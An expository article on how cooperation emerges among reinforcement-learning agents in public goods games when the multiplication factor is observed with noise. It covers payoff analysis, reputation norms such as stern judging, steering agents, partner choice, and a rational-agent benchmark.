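# How cooperation emerges among learning agents that are unsure whether their interests align

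## What does it mean for agents to be unsure whether their interests align?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies programs that learn by trial and error alongside each other. A standing question in the field is when such programs come to cooperate, with each contributing to a result that several share. Researchers have mostly trained agents for one kind of situation at a time. In some situations an agent clearly benefits from helping the others, and in others it clearly doesn't. Social dilemmas fall in between, because each agent does better by holding back but all of them do badly when everyone holds back. People face all of these situations in daily life, and often can't tell at first which one they are in. Nicole Orzan, Erman Acar, Davide Grossi and Roxana Rădulescu have put learning agents in the same position, in a line of work named after Orzan's doctoral dissertation, *Cooperation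 under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*.

Suppose two delivery firms each run a software agent with four credits of computing time to spend. An agent can spend the credits on its own firm's routes, where each credit returns one credit of value, or put all four into a traffic map that both firms use. The firms share the map's value equally, and that value depends on the quality of the road data, which neither agent controls. If both agents invest, each firm might get back two credits with poor data, six with average data, or fourteen with excellent data. With average data, both firms gain if both agents invest, but an agent that invests alone gets back only three of its four credits. Each agent has only an estimate of the map's value, which may be badly off. Each agent also knows little about the other and may not meet it again for a long time.

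### The extended public goods game

The example is a public goods game. Each of n players holds an endowment of c coins and decides, without seeing what the others do, whether to contribute all of it or keep all of it. A multiplication factor f scales the pot of contributions, and every player then receives an equal share of the result, contributor or not. The payoff of player i is

$$u_i = \frac{f}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j\, I(a_j) + c_i\,(1 - I(a_i))$$

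where I(a_j) equals 1 if player j contributes and 0 if it keeps its coins. The sum is the player's share of the pot. The last term is whatever it held back.

Economists normally restrict f to values between 1 and n, because the dilemma exists only in that range. Orzan, Acar and colleagues dropped this restriction in a 2023 workshop paper, *Emergent Cooperation and Deception in Public Good Games*, and also trained agents on games with f below 1 or above n. They call the result the extended public goods game. The journal version, *Learning in public goods games* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2025), keeps the extended range. *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024), the training study that supplies most of the evidence on reputation and altered rewards, also uses it.

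With two players and four coins each, every contribution adds 4f to the pot, so each player receives 2f from it. The payoffs are below, with the player's own first and the partner's second.

| | f = 0.5 | f = 1.5 | f = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both contribute | 2, 2 | 6, 6 | 14, 14 |
| Player contributes, partner keeps | 1, 5 | 3, 7 | 7, 11 |
| Player keeps, partner contributes | 5, 1 | 7, 3 | 11, 7 |
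| Both keep | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |

When f = 0.5, a player whose partner contributes gets 5 by keeping and 2 by contributing. If the partner keeps, the player gets 4 by keeping and 1 by contributing. Keeping is therefore a dominant strategy, an action that does best whatever the other player does. When both players keep, they are in a Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions from which no player can gain by changing its own action alone. The outcome (4, 4) is also Pareto optimal, because no other outcome in the column gives one player more without giving the other less.

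At f = 1.5, keeping still dominates because it earns 7 rather than 6 if the other player contributes, and 4 rather than 3 if the other player keeps. Both players keeping is again the only equilibrium, but (4, 4) is no longer Pareto optimal, since both would be better off at (6, 6). This is a prisoner's dilemma. A player that keeps its coins while the other contributes is free-riding, and the temptation to free-ride prevents the pair from reaching the better outcome.

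At f = 3.5, contributing becomes the dominant strategy. A player earns 14 by contributing and 11 by not contributing if its partner contributes, and 7 rather than 4 if its partner does not, so a purely selfish player contributes. In equilibrium both players contribute, and their payoffs of (14, 14) are also Pareto optimal.

Following a single coin shows why the changes fall at f = 1 and f = n. A contributed coin becomes f coins in the pot, and the contributor gets f/n coins back. The group therefore gains if f exceeds 1, but the contributor gains only if f exceeds n. *Learning to Cooperate under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, a set of lecture slides by Grossi, Orzan and colleagues, explains that when f is between 1 and n, it is better not to invest, while hoping that the others do. This range widens as the group grows. A factor of 3.5 makes contributing profitable in a pair, but in a group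 of ten it returns only 0.35 of a coin for each coin contributed.

At f = 2 in the two-player game, a player earns 8 if its partner contributes and 4 if not, whatever it does itself, so it has no selfish reason to prefer either action. The workshop paper's formal proposition wrongly counts full cooperation between two players as a weakly dominant equilibrium for every f from 1 up to and including n. Within that range, the claim holds only at f = n. In the same paper's matrix for f = 1.5, contributing always costs the player one coin.

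### Contributing as a gift with a price

The two-player game depends only on what contributing costs a player and what it gives the partner. A player who contributes c coins gets cf/2 back, so contributing costs c(1 − f/2). The partner also gets cf/2. With four coins, a player at f = 0.5 pays 3 to give its partner 1. At f = 1.5 it pays 1 to give 3. At f = 3.5 the cost is −3, so the player earns 3 by giving its partner 7.

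Subtracting the cost from the benefit gives the net effect on the pair, c(f − 1), which turns positive at the first threshold, f = 1. The cost turns negative at the second threshold, f = 2.

The conversion is useful because much of the theory of cooperation speaks the language of costs and benefits. Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, describe the standard model, the donation game: a cooperator pays a cost to give its partner a larger benefit. The two-player public goods game has exactly that form when f lies between 1 and 2, with a benefit-to-cost ratio of f/(2 − f). The ratio is 3 at f = 1.5. It falls to 1 as f approaches 1 and grows without limit as f approaches 2. Hauert and McAvoy add that a single public goods game in a group of n amounts to each member playing n − 1 such pairwise games, at least in a population without spatial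 or social structure. (Their formula subtracts the contribution from a baseline of zero instead of counting the coins a player keeps. That shifts every payoff by the same c and changes no decision.)

In the donation game, contributing lowers an agent's own payoff by the same amount whether or not its partner contributes. This property is known as "equal gains from switching", the term Hauert and McAvoy use.

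### What "alignment" covers here

The researchers label games with f below 1 competitive, games with f between 1 and n mixed-motive, and games with f above n cooperative. In the 2024 training study, Orzan and colleagues also describe incentives as fully misaligned in competitive games and fully aligned in cooperative ones. "Fully aligned" is a reasonable description, but "fully misaligned" is misleading.

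At f = 0.5, both players prefer (4, 4) to (2, 2), and keeping the coins is the best action both for each player alone and for the pair. At f = 0, contributed coins vanish, so a player earns 4 by keeping and 0 by contributing, whatever its partner does. The players are not rivals in this case, because neither can affect the other's payoff.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Allan Dafoe, Edward Hughes and colleagues, uses a broader classification. A game is one of "pure conflicting interest" only if a gain for one agent always goes with a loss for the other, and one of "pure common interest" only if their payoffs always rise together. All other games have mixed motives. The game at f = 0.5 is therefore mixed, because both players gain if they both switch from contributing to keeping. The game at f = 3.5 is, strictly, mixed too. If only one player contributes, the contributor gets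 7 and the free-rider gets 11, so each would rather the other contributed.

The conflict in a game can be located more exactly with a result by Kalai and Kalai, which *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) relies on. They observed that any two-player game splits in exactly one way into a team game, in which both players always receive the same amount, and a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The team part is the average of the two payoffs, and the zero-sum part is half their difference. In the extended public goods game with four coins, the zero-sum part is the same at every value of f. A player that keeps its coins while its partner contributes gets 2 more than the average and the partner gets 2 less. When both act alike, the zero-sum part is zero.

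All the influence of f lies in the team part.

| Contributors | f = 0.5 | f = 1 | f = 1.5 | f = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| One | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Both | 2 | 4 | 6 | 14 |

The only game in the family that is pure conflict is therefore the one at f = 1, on the boundary between "competitive" and "mixed-motive". There the payoffs always add up to 8, so the players can only move coins between them. Below 1, the players again share an interest, but now it is in keeping their coins. Keeping is also best for each player individually, so private and common interest align, as they do above f = 2. They conflict only when f is between 1 and 2.

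Agents in these experiments are unsure whether a contribution benefits the agent itself, only the pair as a whole, or nobody. "Uncertain alignment" is a loose name for this, and the looseness affects how one reads the results. At f = 0.5, each contribution destroys half of what goes in, so a low cooperation rate (the share of decisions in which agents contribute) is the right outcome. A remedy that raises cooperation there leads agents into a mistake, even if their behaviour looks generous.

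### Doubt about the game and doubt about the partner

Social psychologists and economists distinguish environmental uncertainty, about what the environment will yield, from social uncertainty, about what other people will do. *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to artificial agents. An agent faces environmental uncertainty if it doesn't know how much the traffic map will be worth, and social uncertainty if it doesn't know whether the other firm's agent will invest in the map.

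The experiments model uncertainty about the game as noise on f. Each agent observes the true f plus a random error, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and any negative observation is set to 0. Payoffs still depend on the true f, so a wrong observation can lead an agent to the wrong action but does not change what that action earns. Since each agent has its own error, two agents in the same game may observe quite different values, and neither knows what the other observed.

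The training study sets σ to 2, which is a lot of noise for games whose factors run from 0.5 to 3.5. A game with a true f of 0.5 gives a reading above 2, on the cooperative side of the threshold, about 23 per cent of the time. Readings fall below 2 equally often when the true f is 3.5.

The multi-objective paper splits each payoff into a collective component, the player's share of the pot, and an individual component, the coins the player kept. At f = 1.5, a lone contributor receives 3 from the pot and keeps 0, while its free-riding partner receives 3 and keeps 4. The kept coins are certain, so the noise affects only the collective component. That component depends on both f and the partner's choice, and Orzan and colleagues therefore treat a contribution as a risky investment.

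In this game, an agent that cares only about its payoff in the present round can decide whether to contribute from an estimate of f alone, because contributing lowers its payoff by c(1 − f/2) whatever its partner does. The partner's choice affects the agent's payoff but not which action is better. Doubt about the partner matters to the decision once the agent's present actions affect how others treat it later, as they do when agents have reputations.

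This clean separation depends on the linear payoff formula and is easily lost when the formula changes. Suppose the multiplication factor were 1 for a single contributor and 2 when both contribute, a simple case of the increasing returns that Hauert and McAvoy analyse. With four coins each, contributing would then pay 8 against 6 if the partner contributes, and 2 against 4 if it does not. The best action would depend on the partner, so an agent that knew the payoffs perfectly could still be unsure whether to contribute. Hauert and McAvoy quote an earlier review as saying that nobody has reported a linear public good outside behavioural experiments. The linear game is useful for isolating doubt about incentives, but it is a less accurate model of most real shared resources, where that doubt is likely to be hard to separate from doubt about what the partner will do.

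*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) separates the doubts differently. In one of its experiments, AI agents see every past action but no payoff table. After each round, an agent receives only a private, noisy observation of its own payoff, which it uses to weigh a finite set of hypotheses about the game, so its doubt about incentives can shrink as play goes on. The prompt reduces its doubt about what the opponent intends to do. In the training study, the agent gets its noisy reading before it acts, and its decision rule uses only the current reading. Because it cannot average over earlier readings, it is no surer of f in the last round of an encounter than in the first.

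### How the agents learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that were rewarded. The information it acts on is its state, which here is mainly its reading of f. Its policy is the rule that maps states to actions. The agents in the core experiments are all independent learners, meaning that each adjusts its own policy from its own rewards and treats the others as part of the environment. An agent is not given the payoff formula and has no concept of a dilemma.

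Q-learning keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each combination of state s and action a. The number estimates the total reward that follows from taking that action in that state. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, give the usual update:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\text{reward} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

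The learning rate α sets how far each new experience moves the estimate. The discount factor γ sets how much the agent values rewards from the next state s′ onwards. The agent mostly picks the action with the higher estimate but, with a small probability ε, picks one at random.

Suppose, for example, that γ is 0, f is 1.5, and the partner contributes half the time. The table's entry for contributing then hovers around 4.5, the average of 6 and 3, and the entry for keeping hovers around 5.5, the average of 7 and 4. Contributing earns about 1 less than keeping, so the agent learns to keep. If the readings are noisy, the row for a reading of 1.5 collects payoffs from games with different true factors, some well above 2 and some below 1, and its entries drift towards averages over all those games.

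A table needs a separate row for every state, which is unworkable when f can take any value in a range. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that takes the reading as input and outputs an estimated value for each action. Training adjusts the network's weights to move these outputs towards the same kind of target. Experience at f = 2.5 also shifts the estimates at nearby readings such as f = 1.5, which can make those estimates more or less accurate.

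REINFORCE, the algorithm in the 2023 workshop paper, uses a network that outputs the probability of each action directly, without estimating action values. After each batch of play, it raises the probability of actions that earned more than a baseline and lowers the probability of those that earned less.

None of these methods guarantees that independent learners will find the equilibrium of the game. The standard convergence results for Q-learning assume a stable environment in which the current state holds everything relevant to what happens next. Other learners make the environment unstable because they keep changing their behaviour. *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026), which also uses Q-learning among agents that learn side by side, states this limitation explicitly and studies the algorithm as a mechanism of adaptation, without assuming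 that it converges or finds the best policy. Likewise, any cooperation rate from a training run shows only the behaviour that a particular procedure produced, which may differ from what a rational player would do.

Interaction is sparse when an agent meets any given partner so rarely that it cannot base its behaviour on how that partner treated it before. The training study describes its interactions as sparse, even though each pair, drawn from a pool of ten agents, plays 200 rounds. The term still fits because the policy does not take the partner's earlier moves as an input, so an agent cannot respond to a contribution with a contribution or punish a free-rider in the next round. Any knowledge of the partner has to come from outside the encounter, for instance from a public record of the partner's past conduct.

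## What can replace repeated meetings when encounters are rare?

Suppose two agents both know that f is 1.5. If they are likely to meet again, an agent that keeps its coins may lose its partner's later contributions, and that loss can outweigh the gain from free-riding.

### How likely another meeting must be

Suppose both agents contribute until one of them keeps its coins, after which neither ever contributes again. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. With four coins each, mutual contribution pays each agent 4f per round and mutual keeping pays 4. An agent that keeps its coins while its partner still contributes gets 4 + 2f, but only once. Let δ be the chance, after each round, that the same two agents play another. Contributing throughout is at least as good as breaking off if

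$$\frac{4f}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 4 + 2f + \frac{4\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \delta \ge \frac{2-f}{f}.$$

At f = 1.5, the threshold for δ is 1/3. An agent that stops contributing gains one coin now (7 instead of 6) but loses two in every later round (4 instead of 6), so it should keep contributing if it expects an average of at least half a later round. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), which equals one half when δ is 1/3. The threshold also equals the cost of contributing divided by the benefit to the partner. It rises to 0.82 at f = 1.1, where contributing costs more, and falls to 0.05 at f = 1.9.

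For an agent that learns by reinforcement, the discount factor γ has the same role as δ. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked out when cooperation is stable among Q-learners that see what both players did in the previous round. Grim trigger requires γ to exceed cost divided by benefit, the same 1/3, but a single random exploratory move can end cooperation permanently. In their simulations, the agents learned a more forgiving strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players did the same thing last time and defects otherwise. This strategy has a higher threshold, equal to cost divided by benefit minus cost, or cost/(benefit − cost). The threshold is 1/2 at f = 1.5, and when f is 4/3 or less, no discount factor is high enough.

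In large populations, the same two agents seldom meet. If every round pairs N agents at random, an agent has probability 1/(N − 1) of meeting the same partner in the next round, which is 1/3 among four agents, 1/9 among ten and 1/99 among a hundred. A long-lived agent could in principle wait for a later meeting, provided that it recognises every partner and remembers how each one treated it. At f = 1.5, it would then need a discount factor of at least 0.82 in a population of ten, 0.98 in one of a hundred and 0.996 in one of five hundred.

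Cooperation can emerge even when players' lives are too short for most pairs to meet again. Nowak and Sigmund (1998) showed this in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* by simulating 100 players, with 125 random pairs drawn per generation. Each player took part in 2.5 encounters on average, and two players who had met once had only about a 2.5 per cent chance of meeting again in that generation.

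### Help from third parties

Nowak and Sigmund's players relied on indirect reciprocity, in which an agent that helps one partner later receives help from somebody else. They played the donation game, but only one player in each pair could help. Every player had a public score that rose by one when it helped and fell by one when it refused. A player's strategy was the lowest recipient score at which it would help. More successful players left more offspring, which inherited their strategies. After 166 generations, the only remaining strategy was to help anyone whose score was zero or higher.

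This works only if players know a partner's score often enough. Let q be the chance that a player knows it, and suppose that players help anyone they do not know to be a free-rider. At f = 1.5, an agent that contributes nets 2 per encounter (it receives 3 and gives up 1), while a free-rider gets 3 from each partner that does not know its record, or 3(1 − q) on average. Contributing yields more if q exceeds 1/3. In general, Nowak and Sigmund found that the chance of knowing a partner's score must exceed cost divided by benefit. The same fraction governs repeated meetings, but here it applies to the spread of information, so agents can cooperate without meeting twice if enough strangers know what each has done.

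For learning agents, Geng and colleagues derived a version of the condition that includes patience, in which γq must exceed cost divided by benefit. Here γ is the agent's discount factor and q is the probability that a partner sees its label. An agent that keeps its coins saves the cost once, but loses the benefit at its next encounter if the partner sees its bad label. The agent discounts that loss because it comes later. If partners see labels 90 per cent of the time, the discount factor must exceed 0.37 at f = 1.5.

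Cooperation in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations did not last once they allowed occasional mutations. Players who helped everybody slowly spread through populations of discriminating players, who helped only those with a good enough score. When everyone helps, the two types behave the same way, so chance alone could make the indiscriminate helpers common. Defectors then spread by exploiting these helpers, until discriminating players displaced the defectors and the cycle began again.

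### Which conduct should earn a good name

The weakness came partly from how players earned their scores. A player lost a point for refusing to help a notorious free-rider, just as it did for refusing a generous partner. A rule that turns conduct into reputation is called a social norm, and later theorists compared many such norms, usually with only two labels, good and bad. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) compares four norms that differ only in how an agent should treat a partner labeled bad.

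| Agent's conduct | Stern judging | Simple standing | Shunning | Image scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with a good partner | good | good | good | good |
| Defects against a good partner | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Cooperates with a bad partner | bad | good | bad | good |
| Defects against a bad partner | good | good | bad | bad |

Image scoring is the two-label form of Nowak and Sigmund's rule. Most of the experiments with learning agents use the stern judging norm. Its four cases are related as follows, with numbers for f = 1.5.

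- An agent that contributes to a good partner pays 1 and stays good, so its next partner has reason to give it 3.
- An agent that keeps its coins from a good partner saves 1 and turns bad. If its next partner sees the label and acts on it, the agent loses 3.
- An agent that keeps its coins from a bad partner also saves 1, but it stays good. Punishing a free-rider therefore costs it nothing.
- An agent that contributes to a bad partner turns bad. This looks harsh, but without it, agents that support free-riders would be as well regarded as agents that refuse to.

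Under image scoring, an agent that withholds its coins from a free-rider gets a bad label itself, and its next partner may punish it for having punished. A self-interested agent then does better by contributing to everybody, which leaves the population open to exploitation. Under shunning, an agent that meets a bad partner gets a bad label whatever it does, so one mistaken label can spread through a population of blameless agents. Simple standing avoids both problems, and it differs from stern judging only in letting agents help free-riders without penalty.

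Stern judging also did best when norms evolved. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, simulated 64 tribes of 64 individuals, each tribe with one of 256 possible norms. Individuals copied successful members of their tribe, and when two tribes came into conflict, the loser's norm shifted towards the winner's. Stern judging emerged under every form of conflict they simulated. The researchers attribute its success to its lack of ambiguity, since every encounter has one good move and one bad one, and any agent can regain a good label with a single good move. When they ran the simulation with one fixed norm at a time, image scoring did considerably worse than the other norms they tested.

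Stern judging and simple standing both belong to the "leading eight", a set of norms that Ohtsuki and Iwasa found in an exhaustive search. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* explains that these norms bring cooperation close to 100 per cent when everyone adopts them, and that they resist invasion. Such results usually assume that everyone sees the same label and that labels are nearly always right. Pacheco and colleagues, for example, set the chance of a wrong judgement at one in a thousand. The results also assume that keeping one's coins from a good partner is an offence. But when agents can misread f, one that keeps its coins may be making a mistake or may be right to keep them.

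### Learners that have a good norm and ignore it

The theory so far is about whether cooperation survives once it exists. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents that start from nothing will learn to cooperate. They put ten Q-learners in a population where a central authority labelled everyone by stern judging, with an error rate of one in a thousand. The agents played a donation game in randomly matched pairs, with 200 encounters per episode, for 10,000 episodes. They explored 10 per cent of the time and were patient, with a discount factor of 0.99. The researchers ran each setting with 20 random seeds.

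The agents mostly learned to defect. When the benefit was ten times the cost, they reached about 40 per cent cooperation. When it was five times the cost, stern judging produced hardly more cooperation than a norm that labels everyone bad. At that same ratio, evolutionary models in which agents copy successful peers predict 70 to 75 per cent cooperation for a population of the same size. In the two-player public goods game, a ratio of five corresponds to f = 1.67 and a ratio of ten to f = 1.82. At f = 1.5 the ratio is only three, which makes the game harder than in either of those cases.

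This failure occurs even though a discount factor of 0.99 and reliable public labels easily satisfy the thresholds. The thresholds determine only whether cooperation is an equilibrium, and universal defection is an equilibrium as well. If nobody acts on labels, an agent that gives up reward to earn a good one gains nothing. Anastassacos and colleagues compare the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by catching a stag together, but a hunter who doubts the other does better to catch a hare alone. Early in training, the agents act almost at random, so labels reveal little about how their bearers will behave, while the gain from defecting is immediate and certain. By the time labels could be informative, most agents have stopped cooperating.

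Cooperation emerges more easily in evolutionary models because agents can copy the strategy of a successful agent. Zheng and colleagues point out that copying requires individuals to see each other's strategies and payoffs, which is often unrealistic. An independent learner has to discover for itself that a good reputation leads to higher payoffs, and it can only do so if enough others already treat agents with good reputations better.

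Even agents that want to cooperate have to agree on what the labels mean, because to them "good" and "bad" are just 1 and 0. Under stern judging, an agent that cooperates with 1s and defects against 0s always earns a 1, and an agent that does the reverse always earns a 0. If everyone follows the same rule, the population cooperates fully, whichever rule it is. If half of the ten agents follow each rule, each agent cooperates only with those that share its rule, who make up four of its nine possible partners.

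Anastassacos and colleagues identify two coordination problems. Agents must agree on how to act on each other's reputations and, when no central authority assigns those reputations, they must also agree on a norm for assigning them.

### Steering agents and imagined copies

Their first remedy was to add agents that do not learn. These steering agents always cooperate with partners labelled good and defect against the rest, so a good label brings a benefit from the first round. The runs lasted 50,000 episodes, at a benefit-to-cost ratio of five. Cooperation changed little until steering agents made up 20 per cent of the population, two agents in ten, and then rose abruptly. The same proportion was enough in populations of other sizes. Most of the learners adopted the steering agents' rule, and the reverse rule disappeared. Steering agents did not have this effect under the norm that labels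 everyone bad, so the effect depended on informative labels as well as cooperative agents.

The other remedy left the population alone and changed the rewards. Each agent received a mixture of its actual payoff and the payoff it would have earned against a copy of itself. A defector does badly against its copy and a cooperator does well. With these rewards, cooperation reached at most about 75 per cent. Nearly 90 per cent of the agents used a conditional rule, but some runs ended with the population split between the two camps. An agent that imagines playing itself learns that cooperating is good, and learns nothing about which label the others have settled on. (The paper's account of the best mixture is inconsistent. It names two different values for the weight, and what it calls full introspection corresponds, in its own formula, to no introspection at all.)

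The two remedies worked better together. When 5 per cent of the agents were steering agents and self-play rewards were also used, cooperation reached at least 90 per cent. This result must come from a population of more than ten agents, since 5 per cent of ten would be half an agent.

The hardest test removed the central authority. After each encounter, a randomly chosen agent judged both players and received no reward for judging well. Without remedies, the agents defected. When steering agents made up half the population, the learners still cooperated only 30 per cent of the time. Adding self-play rewards raised cooperation to 80 per cent, and in about three-quarters of cases the agents settled on image scoring, a norm that theorists regard as weak. Image scoring is perhaps the easiest norm for learners to find, because a judge needs to look only at what an agent did. But this population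 was far from organising itself, since half its members followed a fixed script.

### How far the pessimism holds up

Later results suggest that the failure with a central authority had much to do with the learning algorithm. In *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chiva Gil (2026) trained 500 Q-learners that met at random and played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. When a central authority supplied the labels, the population learned to cooperate under stern judging and simple standing, without steering agents or altered rewards, but collapsed into defection under image scoring and shunning. In the successful runs, discriminating agents and defectors competed until the discriminating agents passed a critical number, after which the rest followed quickly. That number was lower under stern judging than under simple standing. The results are preliminary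 and come from a three-page summary of a doctoral project, but they match the evolutionary theory for all four norms.

Chiva Gil found that two design choices matter, the details of the update and what the agent sees. What the agent sees matters because Q-learning credits an action for its later effects only through the value of the state that follows. If the state shows only the next partner's label, the next state is the same on average whether or not the agent contributed. The agent's estimate of the value of contributing then never includes the benefit of a good reputation, so the agent learns to defect however patient it is. If the state also includes the agent's own label, contributing to a good partner leads to a more valuable state. Chiva Gil's agents see both labels. The 2021 paper describes its agents in one place as acting on both labels and in another as seeing only the partner's,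 so its low cooperation rates may partly be due to agents not seeing their own labels rather than to any weakness of reputation itself.

Chiva Gil reports that more random updates helped populations reach the tipping point. Geng and colleagues found a similar effect in a stag hunt without reputations, where agents that started out defecting switched to cooperating sooner when they learned from smaller batches of experience. In a small batch, chance can make cooperation look better than it has been on average, and an agent that then tries cooperating may discover that it is worthwhile.

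In a simulation by Geng and colleagues, 100 Q-learners moved from universal defection to discriminating cooperation under image scoring, whereas Chiva Gil found that cooperation collapsed. However, the researchers programmed the agents to always defect against bad partners, so the agents learned only how to treat good ones. Image scoring fails because agents have a reason to stop punishing, which these agents could not do. The benefit of cooperation was also five times its cost, and the discount factor γ was 0.999, far above the threshold. For the leading eight norms, Geng and colleagues found that cooperation is stable with reliable labels if γ exceeds the cost divided by the benefit, and that learners starting from defection can reach it.

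Their analysis shows that two identical Q-learners can appear to cooperate in a one-shot donation game without reputations if they start with high payoff estimates and explore too little. At a benefit-to-cost ratio of three, this can happen at any exploration rate below about 0.42, a range that covers most published experiments. Defecting would still give them a higher payoff, but they have not tried it enough to learn this. In such experiments, a high cooperation rate is therefore better evidence that reputation sustains cooperation if the agents began as defectors, as in Geng and colleagues' simulations, or if a norm that should not support cooperation produces none under the same settings.

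Other researchers changed the learning rule. In *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), a learner builds models of its opponents and uses them to trace how its conduct will affect the way they treat it later. It learned to discriminate sharply between partners, but its opponents followed simple standing or stern judging throughout. The learner had no coordination problem to solve, because its opponents already agreed on what the reputation labels meant. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), agents with low reputations learn mainly from their own experience, while agents with high reputations give more weight to information from their neighbours. Cooperation rose even though a good reputation brought no direct reward.

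### Choosing partners

Agents can also use reputation to choose whom they meet. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019), each of 20 agents picked a partner every round after seeing every other agent's last action. The chosen agent could not refuse. The pair then played a prisoner's dilemma in which each received 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one cooperated, the defector received 4 and the cooperator 0. The agents received no other reward. Adding 3 to every payoff gives 6, 4, 7 and 3, which are the payoffs of the public goods game at f = 1.5 with four coins.

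With random matching, all agents learned to defect. With partner choice, averaged over 14 runs, the population went through four phases. At first, agents chose partners badly and defected, because a record of cooperation didn't attract partners. By about episode 2,500, they had learned to pick cooperators and exploit them. But cooperators were chosen more often, so they had more chances to meet each other. From about episode 5,000, agents increasingly defected against partners who had defected in their last encounter, and exploitation became less profitable. By episode 10,000, about 90 per cent of chosen partners had cooperated in their previous encounter, and after 15,000 most encounters ended in mutual cooperation.

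The most common strategy was tit-for-tat, in which an agent copies its partner's last action. Since that action was usually towards someone else, this was indirect reciprocity under something close to image scoring, and it had the same defect. An agent that punished a free-rider had a defection on record, and others then avoided it. During the third phase, agents that always cooperated earned the most, because they benefited when others punished free-riders but did not suffer the consequences of punishing. Tit-for-tat still spread. Anastassacos and colleagues suggest that this was because defectors could not distinguish unconditional cooperators from tit-for-tat players that had just cooperated, so attempts at exploitation often ended in mutual defection.

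These agents saw everybody's latest move, a demanding assumption in a large population. Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, removed this assumption in the same game with 30 agents. When each agent knew only how others had last treated it, exploitation became the most common outcome. The agents still met the same partners repeatedly, since they chose on average only 1.5 different partners per episode. But they could not tell when agents outside this small circle became better partners, and they were slow to leave a partner that had changed for the worse.

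Leung and colleagues changed the result by having one randomly chosen third agent watch each encounter and remember both players' actions. Agents then chose an average of 4.26 different partners per episode, and after about 17,000 episodes more than 90 per cent of encounters ended in mutual cooperation. With 50 agents the figure fell to about 85 per cent, and adding a second witness brought it back above 90. In a separate test without witnesses, agents that could look up a partner's latest action 30 per cent of the time reached about 85 per cent mutual cooperation. This lookup rate is close to the one-third that Nowak and Sigmund's formula gives for this game, but the formula assumes random matching and the agreement may be a coincidence.

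In both partner-choice experiments, agents that explored more learned faster but cooperated less by the end. When Leung and colleagues raised the exploration rate from 1 to 5 per cent, mutual cooperation stayed below 80 per cent. More agents had learned to cooperate with everyone, and the population was less able to resist defectors, much as in Nowak and Sigmund's cycles.

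## What should a rational agent do when it cannot tell which game it is in?

In the experiments on reputation and partner choice, the payoffs stayed the same between encounters, so agents could learn by trial and error what cooperating cost them. If f changes between encounters and each agent sees only a noisy reading of it, even a perfect reasoner will sometimes choose wrongly between contributing its coins and keeping them. A trained agent that cooperates 40 per cent of the time may therefore have learned badly, or may be doing as well as its information allows.

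The rational benchmark separates these cases. It is the cooperation rate of a self-interested agent that knows the range of games and the noise, and draws the correct inference from its reading. The benchmark figures below are new calculations from the payoff formula and noise model of Orzan and colleagues, not results from the published papers.

### The decision rule

With n players, contributing c coins changes an agent's payoff by c(f/n − 1). The agent doesn't know f, but it can average this change over the values of f that are plausible given its reading x:

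$$E[\text{gain from contributing}\mid x] = c\left(\frac{E[f\mid x]}{n} - 1\right)$$

A rational agent should contribute if its estimate of f, given its reading, exceeds n. Each player has its own reading, so the other players' choices carry information about f, but they don't affect which action is better. The rule is therefore a dominant strategy. An agent that cares only about its average number of coins can ignore the uncertainty around the estimate, but a risk-averse agent would want a higher estimate before giving up coins that it could keep for certain.

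In the training study, f is drawn uniformly from between 0.5 and 3.5, and a rational agent has to combine its reading with this knowledge. A reading of 3.5 may come from a lower f plus a positive error, but it can't come from a higher f, because 3.5 is the maximum. High readings are therefore too high on average. With σ = 2, an agent that reads 3.5 should estimate f at only 2.26, and even a reading of 5 should raise its estimate only to 2.49. With σ = 0.5, an agent that reads 3.5 should estimate f at 3.10.

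With two players, the agent should contribute whenever it reads more than 2. The range of games is symmetric around 2, and the noise is also symmetric, so at a reading of exactly 2, each possible f above 2 is as likely as the one equally far below it. The agent's estimate is then also 2, and higher readings give higher estimates. Setting negative readings to 0 doesn't change the cutoff, because the agent keeps its coins in either case. The probability of a reading above 2 is Φ((f − 2)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

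| True f | No noise | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 3.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

Noise makes a rational agent cooperate more in games where a well-informed agent would never contribute, and less in games where a well-informed agent always would. Average cooperation over the whole range of f from 0.5 to 3.5 stays at one half however large σ is. In the four games that the training study uses for testing (f = 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3.5), the benchmark average rises from 0.25 without noise to 0.43 at σ = 2. Rational caution therefore should not cause a general fall in cooperation here.

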